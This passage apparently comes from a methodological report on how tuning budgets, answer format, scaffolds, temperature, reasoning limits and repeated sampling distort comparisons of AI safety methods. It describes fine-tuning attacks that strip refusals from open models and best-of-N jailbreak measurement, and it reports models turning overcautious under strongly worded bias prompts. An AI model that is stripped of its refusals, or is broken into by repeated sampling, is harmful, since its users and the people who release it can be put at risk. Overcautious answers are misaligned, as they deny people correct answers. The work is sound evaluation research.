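Another approach is to compare methods across many configurations. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, plotted forgetting against utility for about 2,400 settings of seven methods. For each method, they drew a curve showing the most utility it kept at each level of forgetting, then compared the areas under the curves. An area of 1 means reaching the target level of forgetting without losing any utility. Their method, PINT, averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged more than 0.90.

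With a curve, nobody has to decide in advance how much utility a given amount of forgetting is worth. The search budget still matters, because every point on the curve is the best of many runs. The work took roughly 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, which few groups could devote to one comparison.

### When both the safeguard and the test have settings

Safeguards for openly released models are harder to compare because anyone who downloads such a model can alter it. To test whether the model's refusals survive, a tester has to choose settings for the alteration, and a weak test makes any safeguard look good. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), who propose such a safeguard in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, accept that it has to hold when the attacker controls the training settings, within some budget.

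Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built this into their measurements of 21 open models. For every pairing of a model with one of nine tests, an automated search ran 40 trials with different settings. Each trial $i$ produced a harmfulness score $h_i$ from 0 to 1, which reflects how far the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. It also produced a score $a_i$ on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If $a_0$ is the model's MMLU-Pro score before the test, the reported result is

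$$\max_{i \le 40}\ \{\,h_i : a_i \ge 0.9\,a_0\,\},$$

the worst harmfulness found among trials that cost the model no more than 10% of its general ability.

Searching for the worst case makes sense for the same reason as elicitation in capability tests. Without the ability limit, the search could settle on a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. In one case, the trial with the highest harmfulness had cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The choice of limit is a judgment, and raising it from 10% to 20% produced higher harmfulness scores. Hossain and colleagues also used only 560 MMLU-Pro questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. Under the 10% limit, a model that starts at 45% may lose 4.5 points, so chance could determine whether a borderline trial counts.

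The limit does not penalise a safeguard for damage it did to the model before the test. A published version of Llama 3 with a safeguard called TAR had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the plain model's, but it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the plain model. A comparison therefore needs to include both worst-case harmfulness and the MMLU-Pro score.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven safeguards to three models using the default settings from the original papers, and found that most made little difference. Because the default settings could explain the poor results, they tuned two of the safeguards, Booster and a version of TAR. They first searched for the settings that made a deliberately weak test most damaging to the unprotected model. They then held that test fixed and chose the safeguard settings that gave the lowest harmfulness. Finally, they searched the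 settings of both the weak test and the full-strength one again, this time against the tuned safeguards. This last step matters because a safeguard tuned against one version of a test may resist only that version.

Tuning reduced harmfulness under the weak test. With Booster, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. With TAR, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3. In five of the six pairings of safeguard and model, the tuned version also reduced general ability less than the default did. Under the strong test, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version, tuned or not.

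This is good evidence that the default settings understated how well both safeguards can perform against the kind of weak test that some of their designers had in mind. It is weaker evidence that tuning cannot help against a strong test, because Hossain and colleagues tuned the safeguards only against the weak one. They showed that those gains did not carry over to the strong test, but nobody yet knows how well settings chosen against the strong test would perform.

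### The luck of a single training run

Training involves chance even when every setting is fixed. A random seed determines, for example, the order in which the model sees its examples, and changing the seed produces a slightly different model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on safety in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained two small open models further on ordinary, harmless question-and-answer data. Such training is known to weaken refusals. They repeated each set-up with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, producing 150 saved models. Each saved model then responded to 440 unsafe requests, and another model judged whether it had complied.

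In the most extreme case, models that differed only in their random seed complied with 73% to 82% of the requests. Some of that spread may come from the answers rather than the training, because Fraser and colleagues also sampled the answers randomly, as in normal use. Either way, someone who trained and tested one model would have seen only one of these numbers.

A range of 9 points among five runs suggests a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. If that held generally, two equally safe methods with one training run each would differ by 4.4 points on average. With five runs each, their averages would differ by about 2 points. These figures come from the worst case in the study, so most comparisons should be less noisy. But many published differences between methods are no bigger than these.

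GEMMU used a single seed. On Qwen, IDK beat RMU to third place by less than a tenth of a point, and on LLaVA only 3.3 points separate second place from fourth. Another seed could easily reorder these methods, but it probably would not displace GADiff, which leads on LLaVA by more than 26 points.

Fraser and colleagues found the same problem in their own results. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models were more harmful at a higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a study with one seed could have found the opposite. They ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model may be worth more than single runs of five models. Developers can also misuse repeated runs by reporting only the safest of five seeds, and the expected-best formula applies equally to that case.

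### Five rules for a fair comparison

Using one shared configuration takes little effort and looks even-handed, but it favors whichever method the configuration suits. That is likely to be the older method if researchers copy the settings from an older paper, or their own method if they use the settings they developed for it. The RMU and KL Min results show that the advantage can be large enough to determine which method scores better, so a shared configuration is defensible only when earlier tuning has shown that the methods work best at similar values.

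Comparing methods at their published default settings favors those tuned on models and tests similar to the ones in the comparison. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup* that good unlearning settings often fail on a different model or dataset. In their example, finding a good configuration took up to seven rounds of tuning, and changing the model or dataset required six more. Default settings do show what people get if they follow the published recipe, which is the right thing to measure for a finished product whose settings the customer cannot change. But if the claim is that one method is better than another, results at default settings reflect the authors' diligence and luck as well as the quality of the method.

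Giving every method the same number of trials, as OpenUnlearning does with 27, favors methods with few settings. In one test, Shkabrii and colleagues allowed every method nine runs. Plain gradient ascent (GA in the GEMMU table) has only a learning rate to tune, so it got nine learning rates. The other methods got only three, each combined with three values of a second setting. An equal number of trials also favors slow methods, because the limit doesn't include running time. When the task was to forget four Harry Potter books, one training run took two hours with NPO and about 31 minutes with gradient ascent.

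Giving each method equal computing time corrects for this but favors fast methods instead. The size of that advantage depends on what counts as computing time. In the nine-run test, training took about 23 minutes with NPO and 8 with gradient ascent, so about 25 runs of gradient ascent could be trained in the time needed for nine NPO runs. But Shkabrii and colleagues also evaluated each run at eight points during training, which took more than ten minutes each time for either method. With evaluation included, nine NPO runs would take as long as only about ten of gradient ascent. Repeated seeds also use part of the allotted time, which leaves less for trying configurations.

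The last rule is to tune every method until further tuning stops helping, as Wen and colleagues did for optimizers. This favors methods that have many settings and improve a lot with tuning, and teams that can put in the effort. For someone who does little tuning, the winner may perform worse than a simpler method. Yang and colleagues report that late rounds of tuning add little, which would limit the effort needed, but they were proposing a replacement for tuning and so had a reason to emphasize how little it helps.

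Researchers can also stop tuning too soon. When Chew and colleagues tried IDK on fruit with four learning rates, the lowest three left the model's knowledge essentially intact and only the highest worked. A researcher who started low and gave up after three failures would have dismissed a method that came second and third in the full rankings. Researchers can't rely on the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, to decide when to stop either. Yang and colleagues found that it kept moving in one direction while the test results first improved and then got worse. Shkabrii and colleagues had a better stopping rule, which was to widen each range until it ran from settings that barely changed the model to settings that reached the target level of forgetting.

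Tuning until gains stop is the most convincing of the five rules for showing that one safety method is better than another, as long as no chosen value sits at the edge of its range and the researchers retrain the winning configurations with several seeds. If this takes too much compute, giving each method the same number of trials is a reasonable substitute, provided the researchers publish the score from every trial. Readers can then work out how the methods would have compared after a shorter search.

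## Prompt format, sampling settings and scaffolds

After a model is finished, testers still choose the answer format (multiple choice or free response), the instructions, the temperature, the limits on reasoning and output length, and the scaffold.

These settings can distort a comparison in two ways. Write the score of model $m$ under setting $c$ as

$$S_{m,c} = a_m + b_c + e_{m,c},$$

where $a_m$ is the model's own level, $b_c$ is a shift that the setting gives every model, and $e_{m,c}$ is an extra shift for that model alone. If both models run under the same setting, $b_c$ cancels out and only the $e$ terms can reorder them. If two developers use different settings, $b_c$ does not cancel, and even a perfectly uniform shift can put the less safe model ahead.

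### Multiple choice and open answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the broadest test of these choices. Gringras registered the main hypotheses publicly before collecting data, then ran six models from six companies on 2,617 items in four configurations, for 62,808 answers in total. The items came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a sycophancy test checks whether it adopts the user's opinions. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful.

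Gringras first described the results in a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and revised the paper in October. The revision drops 2,696 answers, leaving 60,112. The dropped answers include 2,000 sycophancy answers that were credited to Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A smaller experiment within the study gave five of the models the same 220 items in two formats. The first three rows below are safety tests and the last two are controls:

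| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open answers | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share resisting) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The BBQ gap was much larger in the February post, at 16.2 points, with a multiple-choice score of 83.0%. The revised paper does not explain the change.

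The gaps measure the combined effect of format and scoring, because a program reads off the chosen letter in multiple choice, while a language model judges the open answers and may be lenient. The post replied that a lenient judge would have raised the control scores too. However, listed options make knowledge questions easier, so removing them could lower MMLU scores enough to hide some leniency. The other control has only ten items, which gives it a margin of about 15 points either way. Each test also had its own grading instructions. Gringras now accepts that the controls cannot rule out a lenient judge. This hardly matters for someone comparing two published scores, since those would differ in both format and scoring.

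Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers multiple-choice questions. Scoring the last answer marker in each response instead of the first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%, but made no material difference to the other models' scores. In the notation above, nearly all of the effect of this change is in $e$.

The change of format also affected models unequally. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 gained 2.9 points with open answers and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 32.9, so the two swapped places at the top. The table shows these scores and the effect of a scaffold called map-reduce on the full set of about 500 sycophancy items. Higher scores are better, and ranks are in brackets.

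| Model | Multiple choice, 70 items | Open answers, 70 items | No scaffold, 500 items | Map-reduce, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% (1) | 60.0% (2) | 42.5% (2) | 45.8% (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% (2) | 75.0% (1) | 49.0% (1) | 32.2% (3) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% (3) | 48.6% (4) | 34.6% (3) | 30.4% (4) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% (4) | 53.6% (3) | 32.2% (4) | 33.4% (2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% (5) | 29.3% (5) | 11.0% (5) | 29.8% (5) |

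The change in which model ranks first is less certain than it looks. On the 500-item test, which was also multiple choice, Opus scored higher than GPT-5.2 without a scaffold, so GPT-5.2's lead in the first column may depend a good deal on which 70 items were sampled. The 30-point difference between the two models' format gaps is harder to explain by chance.

### The scaffold that lost the answer options

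The main experiment compared plain use of each model with three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic, a second copy of the model that checks the first answer and may prompt one revision. Map-reduce has the model split a task into sub-questions, answer each separately, and combine the results.

Overall, the models gave safe answers an average of 75.9% of the time without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Only map-reduce seems to matter, and its largest drop was on TruthfulQA, where the average fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

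Gringras then traced what each step received in a sample of map-reduce runs. Half of the 150 tasks had lettered answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions that the models wrote for themselves included any. The models were answering parts of multiple-choice questions without the choices, and saw the options again only at the final step.

To find out how much this explained, Gringras attached the options to every sub-question on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2, and none for Llama 4. Across the five models, map-reduce had reduced the number of safe answers by 173, and adding the options recovered 103, or about 60%. So most of the apparent scaffold effect on these two benchmarks was probably a format effect, though not for every model. The 60% is approximate because the new prompts also told the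 model to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

People who send open-ended requests to a product built on map-reduce do not supply lettered options, so this part of the loss would not affect them, and the test would have understated the product's safety.

Lost options cannot explain the sycophancy results in the table. Map-reduce barely changed the five-model average, from 33.8% to 34.2%, but Opus fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8. One possible reason is that Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, and Llama's about a quarter. Opus resisted sycophancy on 18.7% of items with such mentions and 46.0% of items without them. The items with mentions may have been harder, so the mentions are not necessarily the cause.

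The critic also had larger effects on individual benchmarks than its small average effect suggests. It lowered BBQ scores by about 7.6 points and raised TruthfulQA scores by about 4.1.

### Instructions inside the scaffold

Much of a scaffold's effect depends on the wording of its internal prompts. In a further experiment on 300 BBQ items, Gringras compared using each model without a scaffold to running it through chains of four calls. The chains differed only in how strongly their prompts instructed the model to look for bias. The mildest wording changed no model's score by more than 4 points. The strongest lowered all six models' scores, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral.

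BBQ scores fell mostly on items where the passage contains the answer. The share of "cannot be determined" responses on these items rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, so the models had mostly become overcautious. Such responses count as errors when the passage gives the answer. Similar chains that warned about misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, including Llama 4's by 18.7 points.

Strong wording on BBQ changed the ranking only by swapping GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, but it widened the gap between the best and worst models from 7.6 points to 27.3. A buyer who would have considered the six models equivalent under the other prompt would see that one was clearly worse with the strong wording.

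The benchmark and the scaffold may both need to put instructions in the system prompt, and these can conflict. When Gringras tried a fourth scaffold, the Recursive Language Model, the benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped it from working as designed in all ten GPT-5.2 trials. A tester who hadn't checked would have published a score without knowing that the scaffold had failed.

### Whether one number can rank the models

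Developers and buyers would like to average such results into one safety index. That only makes sense if models keep roughly the same positions from one benchmark or scaffold to the next. The generalizability coefficient measures this. With $n_s$ scaffolds and $n_b$ benchmarks it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{ms}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mb}^2}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_{msb}^2}{n_s n_b}}.$$

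Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance of the models' underlying safety levels, and the other terms are the variances of the model-specific effects of scaffolds, benchmarks and combinations of the two. A value of 1 means the index reflects only stable differences between models, and 0 means it reflects none.

The February post reported a coefficient of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that no composite index of these results had any reliability. That claim was too strong, because the interval also included values that would indicate a fairly reliable index. The revised coefficient is 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Restoring the discarded answers reproduces the old value. Those answers could have lowered the coefficient because the ones wrongly credited to Gemini 3 Pro gave it 6.0% on sycophancy, the lowest score of any model, while it had the highest average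 on the other tests.

Gringras estimates $\sigma_m^2$ at about 0.00069, which is a standard deviation of 2.6 points between models. A coefficient of 0.251 then implies that individual reactions add about 4.5 points of noise to each model's average. More benchmarks would reduce the noise, but even with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds the projected coefficient is only 0.51. The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models, leaving out Gemini, which had no valid sycophancy results. The calculation shows that nobody should base a release decision on this composite index, but it can't show that composite indices in general are worthless.

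Another reason for caution is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and an earlier Claude model had written the sycophancy items. Leaving Opus out reduces the average map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points and makes the small effects of the other two scaffolds statistically insignificant, but this check cannot show whether the prompts or answer-reading rules suit Opus. The format experiment was also exploratory, unlike the main comparison. The scaffolds were simple versions without outside search, and the study did not measure dangerous capabilities or deception.

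### Temperature and random seeds

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 answers in all. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.0.

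Some labels flipped even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove chance, partly because graphics processors can round numbers slightly differently from run to run. A tiny difference can change a word and then everything after it. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests. The judge also added noise, giving mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen's answers were identical. If that rate held for all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips, compared with the 81 that Larsen counted for that model. The rate may not hold, but the 7.8% figure clearly overstates how often the models themselves changed their behavior.

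Higher temperatures did not unsettle all four models equally:

| Model | Requests with mixed labels, temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Llama went from second steadiest to least steady. Gemma was the steadiest model but refused least often, 78.5% of the time, so a steady model is not necessarily a safe one. Flips in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave a model's harmful-response rate almost unchanged. In Larsen's data, full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.0, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. By contrast, Fraser and colleagues had found their Llama models somewhat more harmful at a higher temperature.

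A benchmark with many borderline requests will be much more sensitive to temperature than one with few. In Larsen's analysis, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label. None of the requests about self-harm were unstable.

Capability tests show similar sensitivity. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. When they ran the same test twice, averaging 64 answers per question, scores differed by at most 1.4 points. Using another version of the same mathematics problems changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Changing the order of the answer options, or which one was correct, mostly changed them by more than 5 points. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed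 scores by less than 2 points. With some seeds, a small model matched or beat a larger one.

### Reasoning effort

Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, and testers can limit this or switch it off. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests, sampling 32 answers per request with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome was the same with thinking on and off for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set. Where it changed, thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests would show thinking making three models less safe and one safer, but it would not measure the opposite change in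 their helpfulness.

A setting can shift every model's score in the same direction and still change their ranking. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on about 2,000 harmful requests, with thinking off and on. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion model, and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion model. The largest model went from the lowest share to the highest. Its lead over the 14-billion model with thinking off is small enough to be due to chance, but it was clearly worse than that model with thinking on.

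These effects do not always run in the same direction. *SafeRBench* (2025), which also switched thinking on and off in Qwen3 models, found that thinking made the mid-sized models safer and only the smallest and largest riskier. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the effect of thinking seems to depend on the test as well as the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that more reasoning effort improved safety at every input length tested, with diminishing gains. This is consistent with what Ri and colleagues found in the smaller GPT-OSS model.

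The name of a reasoning setting may also be a poor guide to how much reasoning took place. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice accuracy, turning reasoning on added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens then added between 0.5 and 2.1 points across four model families. At a medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens allowed, so a higher limit could make little difference. Developers who report a reasoning limit should also report the number of tokens used.

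### Output limits

A low token limit matters much more when hidden reasoning counts towards it. A model can use up the limit on reasoning and return an empty answer, which the harness must still score. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) demonstrated this with three reasoning models acting as safety judges. All three returned nothing with a limit of 16 tokens, but classified the same 100 prompts almost perfectly with a limit of 500. Software that treated an empty answer as "safe" would have passed every harmful prompt under the lower limit.

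A 16-token limit is extreme, but ordinary limits can affect one model more than another. A configuration error in Gringras's study capped every output at 1,024 tokens, half the limit in the registered plan for scaffolds. On the XSTest and OR-Bench requests, the final call produced at least 1,000 tokens in 42% of Gemini 3 Pro's analysed answers, compared with under 2% of GPT-5.2's. Of the 625 empty answers in the whole study, 519 had hit the limit.

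Gringras excluded the empty answers but counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe. Under that rule, ReAct lowered Gemini's multiple-choice safety score by 1.6 points. Excluding the unreadable answers as well changed this to a 0.6-point increase.

According to the February post, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore also got different results when they ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model in late 2024. They traced the differences to token limits and to how their software read the answers.

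### Converting a score from one setting to another

A reader cannot correct for answer format by adding a fixed number of points, because the format affects models differently. Open answers raised resistance to sycophancy by 19.6 points on average. Adding 19.6 points to the multiple-choice scores gives 76.7% for GPT-5.2 and 61.7% for Opus, but their actual open-answer scores were 60.0% and 75.0%. The correction leaves GPT-5.2 ahead by 15 points, although Opus led by 15 on the open-answer test.

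Small effects are safer to ignore only when the models' scores are far apart. The mildest four-call chain moved BBQ scores by less than 4 points, but four of the six models started within 2.4 points of each other, so even a shift that small could change their ranking. To compare models that close, a tester has to run both under the same settings, then under a second reasonable set to see whether the order holds.

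## Repeated attempts, averaging and sampling error

Even when two testers use the same settings, one may send each request to the model once and the other a hundred times. Both may call the result an attack success rate, although they measured different quantities.

### One attempt and K attempts

Suppose a model has a chance $p_i$ of answering item $i$ unsafely on any one attempt. The one-attempt rate is the average of these chances over all $n$ items. If attempts are independent, the chance of $K$ safe answers in a row is $(1-p_i)^K$, so the chance of at least one unsafe answer is 1 minus that. The $K$-attempt rate is the average of this second chance:

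$$r_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad r_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^K\big].$$

Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts.

More attempts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model X has a 2% chance of failing on every item, while model Y has a 50% chance on a tenth of the items and never fails on the rest.

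| Attempts per item | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

X looks safer than Y with up to five attempts per request, and less safe with six or more. Which rate matters depends on how persistent the users are. Y gives more unsafe answers if many people each ask once, but if one determined person can keep asking, X will eventually answer almost any request, while Y will answer only the tenth of requests where it is weak.

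A reader cannot calculate the $K$-attempt rate from the one-attempt rate alone. If we applied the formula to Y as if every item had the average 5% chance, we would get 99.4% at 100 attempts, but the true figure is 10%. For a given average, the $K$-attempt rate is highest when every item has the same chance.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the variation between items with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for chances between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The share of items with no unsafe answer after $K$ attempts is then

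$$1-r_K = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The approximation holds for large $K$. Take two models that both have a one-attempt rate of 5%. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=9.5$, the rate at 100 attempts is about 71%. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1.9$, which puts far more items close to zero, it is about 34%. Halving the share of items that are still safe takes about four times as many attempts for the first model and about 1,000 times as many for the second. To predict what a persistent user would find, a tester therefore needs repeated answers to the same items. Even then the formula assumes that the chance stays fixed, which is unlikely if the user learns from each failure.

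*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful only if all $K$ attempts succeed, so the rate is the average of $p_i^K$. This measures how reliable an attack is, and it falls as $K$ grows. Over two attempts, it would be 0.04% for X and 2.5% for Y. A rate described only as "over ten attempts" could therefore be higher or lower than the one-attempt rate.

### 392 answers against one

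Chouldechova and colleagues criticise the published comparison of 0.89 with 0.31, from a test of Llama 2 13B Chat, for setting the best of 392 answers against a single one. The 392 consisted of eight answers under each of 49 combinations of temperature and related settings. The single answer was the model's response to the final version of a prompt that an established method had revised over 500 steps. If a request had a 1% chance of producing an unsafe answer each time, 392 answers would include at least one unsafe answer about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues say a fairer test would also have counted the best of 392 for the established method, using prompts from its intermediate steps.

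They then reran the experiment behind the higher figure to find out whether the settings or the number of answers explained it. They drew 49 answers per request under each of the 49 combinations of settings. The share of single answers that the judge marked unsafe stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one unsafe answer among the 49 (the best-of-49 rate) rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the chance of an unsafe answer on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly more, and those small chances add up over 49 attempts. Someone who saw only the best-of-49 rates would have wrongly concluded that these settings made a typical answer less safe.

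In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a study of 17 attack methods. That study had counted the best of about 50 attempts for each method but only one answer for the unaltered requests, which gave a baseline success rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each unaltered request 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and got 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had reached 0.88, and most were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, and a temperature of 2.0 is far above ordinary use. Still, much of the methods' apparent success may have come from making 50 attempts.

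Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sampled one answer from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 unaltered requests, none of their three judging procedures found an unsafe answer. With 100 answers per request, a language-model judge counted half the requests as failures, and a rule that looked only for refusal phrases counted all of them. If every request had the same chance of an unsafe answer, a rate of 0.7% per answer would produce failures on half the requests. A single pass through the 50 requests would then produce no unsafe answers about 70% of the time.

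Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will flag at least one of 100 safe answers about 63% of the time. Some of the answers that Nguyen and colleagues collected were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so their 50% figure may include such errors.

In the same study, changing the number of attempts allowed reversed the ranking of two attack methods, rewriting and DeepInception, on the model Vicuna. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it drew up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception drew one. When both could draw at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The limit may not explain the whole reversal, because the change also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one.

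Testers can make such results convertible by publishing how many answers to each item were unsafe. If $c$ of $m$ independent answers to an item were unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in any smaller number of attempts $K$ is estimated by

$$1-\binom{m-c}{K}\Big/\binom{m}{K}.$$

If 2 of 100 sampled answers are unsafe, for example, the estimated chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts is about 19%. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that mismatched rates are often impossible to correct afterwards without records this detailed.

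### How many items a comparison needs

Rates that measure the same quantity can still differ by chance, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the requests it could have contained. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply standard statistics to this problem.

Suppose model A fails on 10 of 200 items and model B on 16 of another 200, with one attempt each. Their rates are 5% and 8%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a rate $r$ over $n$ independent items it is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, which gives 1.5 points for A and 1.9 for B. For the difference between separate samples, the squares of the standard errors add:

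$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{200}+\frac{0.08\times0.92}{200}} \approx 0.025.$$

The gap is 3 points, with a standard error of about 2.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8 to 7.8 points, so A may not be safer at all.

Before running a test, Miller recommends calculating its power, the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. If the true rates are 5% and 8%, a test with 200 items per model will find a statistically significant difference only about 23% of the time. When it does, the measured gap will be at least 4.8 points, well above the true 3. To reach the customary power of 80%, each model needs

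$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05\times0.95+0.08\times0.92)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}050 \text{ items},$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The required number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many items.

The standard-error formula is unreliable when a model has no failures, because it gives an error of zero. With zero failures in $n$ items, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is roughly $3/n$, or 6% for 50 items and 1.5% for 200.

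All these figures also assume that the items are unrelated. If a benchmark's 200 items are 40 requests worded five ways each, a model that fails on one version of a request will probably fail on others. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 200 items carry only as much information as 67 unrelated ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates error.

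### Giving both models the same items

The calculation above used different items for each model. When both models answer the same items, a tester can compare them item by item. An unusually hard set then raises both rates, and much of that luck cancels out of the difference. Let $b$ be the share of items on which only A fails and $c$ the share on which only B fails. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

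Items on which the models agree add nothing to $b$ or $c$, so the more the failures overlap, the smaller the error. The table keeps the rates at 5% and 8% and changes only the overlap:

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error, 200 items | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (chance overlap) | 4.6% | 7.6% | 2.5 points | about 1,050 |
| 3% | 2% | 5% | 1.9 points | about 600 |
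| 5% | 0% | 3% | 1.2 points | about 250 |

The last row is only approximate, because 250 items would contain just seven or eight on which the models differ.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks such as programming and mathematics. The variance of a paired difference was usually close to $r(1-r)$, about half of what separate samples would give. If safety benchmarks behave the same way, pairing would cut the requirement from 1,050 items to about 530. But readers cannot do this calculation if two developers publish only their overall rates, even if both ran the same items.

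### More runs or more items

A tester who has only 200 items may run each one ten times and average the results. This removes some of the error but not all of it. With $R$ answers per item, the squared standard error of a model's one-attempt rate is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{1}{R}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right],$$

where the bar means an average over items. Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise from the model's varying answers to the same item. More runs reduce only prediction noise, while more items reduce both.

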